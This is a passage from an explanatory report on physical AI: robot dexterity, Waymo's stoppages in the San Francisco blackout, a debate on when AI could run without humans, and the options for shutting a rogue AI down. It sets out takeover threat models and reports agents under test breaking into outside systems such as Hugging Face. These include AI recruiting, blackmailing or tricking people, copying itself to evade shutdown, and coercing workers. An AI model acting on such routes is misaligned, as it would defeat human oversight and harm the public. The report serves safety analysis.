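The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks Figure's method has a serious gap. In a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that robots can't learn to use their hands skilfully from videos of people, because a video doesn't record what the people felt. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, which register pressure, vibration and slipping. Brooks described an experiment by the neuroscientist Roland Johansson in which a woman lit a match with and without her fingertips numbed. When they were numb,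 she fumbled and took about four times as long, although she could see as well as before.

Brooks also notes that researchers in speech and image recognition spent decades learning how to record and prepare sound and pictures before large-scale training succeeded. Nobody has comparable experience with touch data, and he expects that collecting more video won't make up for this.

Video of people clearly improved what the Helix 2.5 robots could do with their hands, which counts against the claim that video teaches robots nothing useful about handling things. It does not refute Brooks's narrower claim about dexterity, because the three chores involved toys, towels and duvets, which tolerate a clumsy grip. Someone wearing thick gloves could probably do all three, though not thread a needle.

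One reply to Brooks is that other sensors can replace much of what fingertips feel. Physical Intelligence's success at inserting keys with cameras alone is evidence for this. A robot can also estimate force from the current in its motors, because a motor that pushes harder draws more current. This works badly for light touches. Suppose that a finger 8 centimetres long presses on a grape with a force of 0.1 newtons. The torque at its base is

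0.1 N × 0.08 m = 0.008 N·m

If friction in the gears varies by 0.02 newton-metres, the motor can't distinguish the grape from its own friction.

Another reply is to build better hands. Figure 03 has touch sensors in its fingertips and a camera in each palm, which can still see an object when the fingers hide it from the cameras in the head. Figure reports that with this hardware Helix 02 can pick out single pills and push a precise volume from a syringe. These tasks are much closer to what Brooks has in mind than folding towels is. But demonstrations like these don't show how often the robot fails. When Figure showed Helix 02 emptying a dishwasher, The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* noted that the company didn't give error rates or the number of attempts.

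Better hands also leave part of Brooks's objection unanswered. A robot with fingertip sensors can feel the pill, but the Index videos contain no touch data, so the robot can't learn from them how hard to squeeze. That information has to come from the robot's own practice or from people wearing gloves with sensors, and either way it is slower to collect than phone video. Researchers could test whether touch is needed by training two copies of the same model on the same pill or key task, one with the robot's fingertip sensors switched off. If both did equally well, cameras would be enough for that task.

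### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

On the afternoon of 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the electricity company PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The first fire crew to reach the substation found a Waymo car in the way and had to move it. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing with the state regulator, describes this and many other stoppages. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were operating in the affected area. They stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, an average of about twice per car.

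The cars had battery power, and their onboard computers appear to have worked. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that Saturday. But a car sometimes sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. The blackout caused a surge of requests, the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

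Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm, just over three and a half hours after the fire call. If nearly all the 7,000 crossings happened before then, they averaged about 32 a minute. Even if every crossing had led to a request, 70 people could have kept up as long as each check took less than about two minutes. But they also covered other cities, and some were probably off duty.

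The average also hides the surge. Suppose that for 20 minutes the cars send 30 requests a minute and the staff can answer only 20. By the end,

(30 − 20) × 20 = 200 cars

are waiting, and the last of them will wait another ten minutes. Each one may also block the cars behind it. An analysis on the website of Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, observes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so that staff might have to free the cars in a particular order.

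A mobile network failure is another possible cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also knocked out cellular networks, which could have cut cars off from their remote staff. Waymo's account doesn't mention this. In 96% of the stoppages, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to fetch it. That fits well with late answers from remote staff, but it would also fit an intermittent network. Waymo cautions in its filing that it can't always tell whether a car needed the remote help it received.

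Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault in the cars. That is a fair description of the backlog, but the number of available staff mattered so much because the software tended to request confirmation. Waymo could have changed either the staffing or the software before the blackout.

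Waymo's description of its system makes the cars' dependence on these answers easy to miss. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the onboard system remains the "primary, real-time authority" and can reject advice. Senator Markey's office doubts that the cars always ignore dangerous advice, citing a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car. Even a car that can reject advice may wait for it, so during the blackout a remote worker could keep a car at a junction by not answering.

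People also had to retrieve at least 63 cars that stayed put, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. One blocked an ambulance and delayed it by 40 minutes. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold, before the mayor contacted the company directly.

Waymo's cars crossed thousands of dark junctions using their onboard computers. A car steered entirely from a data centre would have had to stop wherever it lost its connection. Waymo's cars still relied on staff thousands of kilometres away, the phone network that connected them to the cars, and crews to collect the cars that didn't move.

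Waymo has since tried to reduce the number of questions its cars send to remote staff. It first sent the cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. At a city hearing in March 2026, its director of product management said that Waymo can now send instructions to the whole fleet during a large outage. The cars then don't need to contact remote staff at a dark light, according to Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo has also given its emergency hotline dispatchers more training and started using a system to handle the most urgent problems first. It declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has for each car, or when it would have more capacity.

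The new method sends one message instead of thousands of separate answers, so it is much harder to overload. A car that has received the message can presumably keep following it after losing its signal. But the message has to arrive before the phone network fails, and an earthquake could knock out the network at the same moment as the traffic lights.

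## Could AI systems do without people? The dispute over physical dependence

In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars needed people to answer their queries and retrieve those that remained stopped. Luna needed shop staff, and GPT-5 needed technicians to load the machines. Researchers disagree about whether much more capable AI systems could do without such people, and about how much safety this dependence provides in the meantime. Some of the disagreement comes from treating three thresholds as one: causing physical harm, holding lasting power with human cooperation, and surviving without humans.

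### Harm, power and survival

Causing physical harm requires the least of an AI system. One success is enough, and the person who carries out the last step needn't know its purpose. A system that opened the wrong valve at a waterworks could cause harm even if its operator shut it down a minute later.

Lasting power is harder to achieve because people have time to respond. A system that controlled a government or a large company would need people to follow its instructions every day, including those who run its servers and power stations. Human rulers depend on others in the same way, yet some dictators have ruled for decades because enough people grew their food and guarded their prisons.

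Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, defined "self-sufficient AI" in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. She used the term for a population of AI systems that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The definition includes the chips, factories, power plants and robots that the systems would need. Just to keep running, the systems would have to repair and eventually replace all this equipment. To grow, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build more power plants, or find some other way to make computers.

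Cotra thinks AI systems might take over the world and keep control of it while people still did key physical jobs. But systems that killed everyone while they still depended on people would also destroy themselves. Physical dependence therefore gives a system a reason not to cause human extinction, but only if its goals include its own survival. Even then, the system could misjudge how long its power stations would run unattended. Physical dependence also doesn't protect against a person who uses a model to hurt others.

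### What a digital system can reach

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, would probably kill everyone. A page on the book's website, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, answers the objection that software on a server can't do much. The page argues that an AI that can talk to users or reach the internet can get help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or just asking people, much as some crime bosses have run their organisations from prison. It can also do anything a hacker or remote worker could do from a computer. If it needs bodies, it can take over robots by hacking or persuasion, or AI companies may voluntarily put it in charge of them. It may not need robots if a couple of helpers with access to a biology laboratory are enough.

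Parts of this have already happened on a small scale. Luna hired painters by phone, and Ginkgo's robots carry out plans that customers send over the internet. Purely digital acts also have victims. In 2026, agents under test broke into the systems of outside organisations, including Hugging Face, an incident OpenAI discusses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The case is strong as an argument about physical harm, because defenders have to watch every route and an attacker needs only one to work once.

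The evidence about lasting power is weaker. The website notes that users demanded GPT-4o, a flattering OpenAI model, back after OpenAI turned it off, and that a language model once drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that didn't exist. Both examples show that a model can attract people without trying. But the crowd wanted to see a parade and presumably went home when there wasn't one, whereas running a power station takes trained people who come back every day. The comparison with a crime boss is better, since some bosses did keep power for years. Even so, a boss in prison gets his food from the prison and relies on associates who already fear him or profit from him.

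The laboratory claim is the most speculative. Its supporters imagine a superintelligence designing something like microscopic machines that reproduce themselves, which a few people would assemble without understanding them. GPT-5's experiment with Ginkgo was far more modest, and it still needed staff to prepare the ingredients. It also suggests a limit on what faster thinking can achieve, because the plates took far longer to incubate than GPT-5 took to analyse them. A better scientist might have needed fewer rounds, and a superintelligence might need very few. We can't tell how few from the present evidence, because no superintelligence exists.

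If Anyone Builds It also notes that the longer AI takes to become very intelligent, the more robots will already exist when it does. Slow progress would give people more time to prepare, but by the end of that time there might be much less physical work that only people could do.

### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years, and she has written in her newsletter that it might happen within five. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars for years, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

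Cotra's forecast starts with AI research. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, she distinguishes three stages in the automation of any kind of work. At adequacy, machines can just barely keep the work going without people, however slowly. At parity, removing the machines would slow the work more than removing the people. At supremacy, the work would go faster without people. Farming is heavily mechanized but has not reached adequacy, because tractors and harvesters still need people to operate them.

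Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. Systems at that level could probably learn new skills, including operating robots and making chips, from far less data than today's models need. Automating AI production would then mainly require building enough machines and installing the systems everywhere. She doubts that regulation or habit would delay this by more than a couple of years, because AI companies and their suppliers have so much to gain from it.

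(Her newsletter gives a modest example of what models could not yet do in January 2026: run a profitable vending machine.)

Lee accepts that the necessary intelligence might exist within ten years, but he expects physical work to take much longer. About six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots made by Starship delivered lunches. They seemed to work well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but he suspects a combination of engineering, maintenance and low profits. Similarly, Waymo's software could handle about 99% of situations ten years ago, but the remaining 1% took far longer than people predicted.

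He sees two main problems with humanoid robots. Their hands are much less capable than human hands, the problem Rodney Brooks stresses, and they break down too often. A prototype may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. Cotra thinks the robots' "brains" hold them back more than their bodies do. Robocurve's experiment gives her view some support, because the success rate doubled when Astra got better tools, even though the arms stayed the same. But the experiment only involved standing up three bottles, so it didn't test how long a robot lasts.

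Their other dispute is about tacit knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left behind only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating chip production would be very profitable, and that a sufficiently good learner could rediscover it by reading the textbooks and improving through trial and error.

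Cotra's first reply is plausible for chip factories, where demand exceeds supply, but less so for the thousands of ordinary suppliers behind them. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, asked about these suppliers, and Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would do most of their work. Her forecast therefore depends heavily on the general learning ability in her second reply. If AI gains that ability, no industry has to be worth automating separately. Otherwise, somebody has to train or build machines for each trade, and Lee's longer timeline looks more reasonable.

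Cotra also suggests that very intelligent systems might direct laboratory research that leads to small, partly biological machines able to reproduce themselves, so the argument doesn't depend entirely on robots. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it might require a different kind of technology that would take decades to develop. He compares it with flight, where engineers have built aircraft that outperform birds in many ways, but nobody can build one that uses as little energy as a bird and lands on a branch.

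### How many people would a largely automated economy need?

Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. They disagree about how far automation could reduce that number before robots can do everything.

She asked Lee to imagine an AI population that needed only a thousand or a few thousand people. These people would have no special skills and would wear cameras and earpieces so that the AI could tell them what to do. Lee thinks a society run this way could be technically possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but would need far more people, perhaps tens of millions. He expects robots to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs, with a person doing the rest, such as carrying parts to a machine or repairing it.

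If 30 million people are necessary now, automating 95% of their work would still leave enough for 1.5 million people, and automating 99% would leave enough for 300,000. Reducing the number to 3,000 would require automating 99.99%. If the AI industry also grew tenfold, 99% automation would leave enough work for 3 million. Whether AI systems could do without people therefore depends on the jobs that are hardest to automate, and progress on easier jobs is weak evidence about them.

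The number grows further because the work is spread across many places. Lee mentions mines, telephone poles and the crawl spaces under buildings where technicians connect cables. If 200,000 such sites each needed a person 1% of the time, the work would occupy 2,000 people full-time. But if travel limited each person to ten sites, it would take 20,000 people, and they would spend most of their time waiting. An AI could leave a humanoid robot at each site instead, which is partly why Lee regards humanoids as the best early warning. If factories keep buying cheaper specialised machines, he expects people to remain necessary.

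Cotra wants to know the number because it affects how feasible a takeover would be. Once an AI system needs only hundreds or thousands of people, it might find enough who are willing, or coerce them. Needing tens of millions would be a safeguard only if those people noticed what was happening, agreed that it was wrong and stopped work together. Most of them already supply electricity, quartz or machine parts to customers they never meet. A miner in Chile doesn't decide whether a data centre on another continent should stay open, and can't easily tell whether a person or a model placed the order. Hired workers can refuse instructions, as they did on RentAHuman, but they seldom refuse ordinary paid work that looks harmless.

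Lee says he would move towards Cotra's view if humanoid robots became cheaper, more reliable and much more numerous faster than he expects, even if their hands stayed clumsy. Cotra says she would expect a longer wait if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years. She would also like someone to map the whole chain of AI production and track how many people are still necessary.

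### From 10,000 robots a year to 100 million

In the debate, Cotra supposes that manufacturers now make about 10,000 humanoid robots a year, and Lee speaks of needing 100 million or a billion. If annual output doubles at a steady rate, the time it takes to grow from 10,000 to 100 million is

doubling time × log₂(100,000,000 ÷ 10,000) ≈ doubling time × 13.3

If output doubles every year, it reaches 100 million after about 13 years. Doubling every nine months would take ten years to reach that level, and doubling about every three years and nine months would take fifty.

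Annual output is not the same as the number of robots in working order, because robots wear out. If they last L years on average and output doubles every T years, the number in service settles at

annual output ÷ (0.693 ÷ T + 1 ÷ L)

The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The table gives the years needed to reach 100 million under different assumptions.

| Output doubles every | Annual output of 100 million | 100 million in service, each lasting 10 years | 100 million in service, each lasting 1 year | 100 million in service, each lasting 1 week |
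|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.6 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 9.5 |
| 1 year | 13.3 | 13.0 | 14.0 | 19.0 |
| 2 years | 26.6 | 24.2 | 27.4 | 38.0 |
| 3 years | 39.9 | 35.1 | 40.8 | 57.0 |

Frequent breakdowns would slow growth mainly by making robots unprofitable, which is Lee's point about repair. With a one-year doubling time, robots that fall apart after a week would delay the result by only about five years compared with robots that last a year. But by then factories would have to make about 5.3 billion robots a year. At $20,000 each, the price of 1X's home robot, that would cost $106 trillion, close to the output of the world economy. Nobody would pay for this, so the doubling would stop long before.

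Owners would repair most of the robots that break down. Suppose that 100 million robots each break down once a week and every repair takes a person eight hours. A technician who works 40 hours a week can repair five, so the fleet needs 20 million technicians. If each robot breaks down only once a year, the fleet needs about 385,000. The number of people an automated economy needs therefore depends directly on how reliable its robots are. If robots that work around the clock can repair each other at the same speed, weekly breakdowns take up only about 5% of the fleet's time and no technicians are necessary, although the fleet still needs a supply of spare parts.

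Cotra and Lee are also closer on speed than their forecasts suggest. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion good robots. Growing from 10,000 to 100 million in that time means doubling every 9 to 18 months. They disagree mainly about when this growth starts. Cotra asks whether it makes sense to extrapolate from the humanoids that companies already sell, while Lee thinks no robot yet has all the necessary characteristics of a human body. Neither gives a measured doubling time for today's output. Even if output is growing fast, the trend could stall once manufacturers have sold to everyone who wants a robot that is slow at chores such as folding towels.

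### Could people switch it off?

A common reply to these worries is that AI runs in data centres, which people can turn off. Whether this works depends on where the model is running, who has to agree to a shutdown, how quickly they can act and what they would lose.

A private model on its developer's own servers is the easiest to stop. The company can decide by itself, and the technical part can be fast. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) describes a mechanism at OpenAI that stops a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of the order. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company trains its most advanced models without live internet access and tests its barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

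Deciding to stop a model is likely to take much longer than 35 seconds. Someone has to notice the problem, work out which model is responsible and accept the cost of stopping it. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 and cited the competitive cost as a reason for common rules. Stopping a model that millions of customers use would cost more, and some customers might object, as GPT-4o's users did.

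Governments have made few preparations for ordering a shutdown. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's top security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In the scenario, the AI controlled robots, drones, and water and power systems. The participants found that they needed to know who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response.

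Shutting down a model is much harder if copies exist elsewhere, since destroying a running instance or a service doesn't destroy the weights. Suppose there are 200 copies and investigators have a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. Their chance of finding all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. To shut down a published model, everyone who holds a copy would have to cooperate, or some authority would have to force them.

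In another RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do alone and quickly if a dangerous AI had already spread around the world. One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics. At full strength, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a conductor one centimetre long, enough to destroy many small components. But a building with metal siding and no windows would weaken the field tenfold, and large data centres may be well shielded. Covering the mainland United States at close to full strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and strike back. The pulse would also wreck power grids, which people need at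 least as much as the AI does.

Another option is to shut down the internet. The companies that run its main networks could stop announcing routes for traffic, but the US government would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based in other countries. The domain name system, the directory that failed for Amazon in October 2025, is an easier target because nine of the twelve organisations that run its root servers are based in the United States. However, copies of the directory would keep most names working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses instead. Physically disconnecting the main exchange points would involve thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and traffic would probably take other routes.

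Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to remove it without the internet to coordinate their work, while payments, public safety services and much else were failing. Vermeer also considers releasing other AI programs to compete with the rogue one for computing power or to hunt it down, but a program capable of doing either might itself be hard to control.

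Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution. This is a serious warning about the worst case, but it doesn't show that people can't switch off a hosted model. He assumes that the AI has spread or is about to spread worldwide and can function without human maintainers, so it has already crossed the threshold that Cotra and Lee are arguing about. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he says would probably be better where the authorities can identify specific targets.

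Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory to research the safety of physical AI, point out that stopping a fleet of robots with onboard models may mean sending people to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent network connection would allow a remote stop, but it would also give hackers a way in and threaten the owners' privacy. Robots still need charging, so cutting the electricity would stop most of today's humanoids within hours. Cutting a hospital's electricity could also stop its ventilators once the backup power ran out.

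Alt and colleagues also worry about robots that build and maintain other robots, and about armies that need few soldiers. Human soldiers can refuse to take part in a coup, but a coup carried out with an automated army may need the agreement of only a few people at the top. Automation could therefore make it easier to hold lasting power well before any AI can survive without humans, and this could benefit a human leader as much as an AI system.

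### What the safety frameworks measure

Large AI developers publish frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, lists twelve such frameworks. Many use capability thresholds, which are levels of a specific ability that would pose severe risk and require new protections. The frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no separate category for robotics or physical autonomy.

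Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers four areas. Three concern misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The fourth covers machine learning research together with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. None of the four is specifically about robots, although Google also develops models for them. The company says it continues to assess whether to add other areas.

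According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The framework also has a second group of less understood risks, including autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself without help. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a new version was coming, so the categories may change.

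Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a different structure, with recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. Robotics and physical action don't appear in its headings and aren't among its main subjects, though the policy's text or an individual risk report may discuss them.

These frameworks mostly measure abilities that a model can use through text and code. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. An attack on a water utility could fall under this definition whether or not the model understands what a pump does.

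This approach is defensible. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about digital reach, a model that can hack, persuade or help design a weapon doesn't need a robot to cause severe harm. A robot that can empty a dishwasher poses little danger to the public, so a threshold based only on manual skill might cover many harmless machines.

But the approach leaves a gap between AI frameworks and older rules for robots. Alt and colleagues write that existing robot safety standards cover only immediate harm from impact, such as an arm hitting a worker, and not a robot handing a knife to a toddler. The European Union's AI Act classifies most advanced physical AI as high-risk, but Alt and colleagues see no good technical way yet to meet its monitoring and oversight requirements.

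The most recent proposals also concern models rather than machines. In November 2026, OpenAI suggested industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. One proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

No test of a single model could measure how close AI is to self-sufficiency, because that also depends on how many robots exist, how often they break and who repairs them. Two models with identical scores could depend on people to very different degrees if people ran the power stations in one country and machines ran them in another. Cotra's count of the people still needed to keep AI running would be a better measure. Andon already records how often people intervene in Beam's vending business, and someone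 could keep the same record for a chip factory or a power station.
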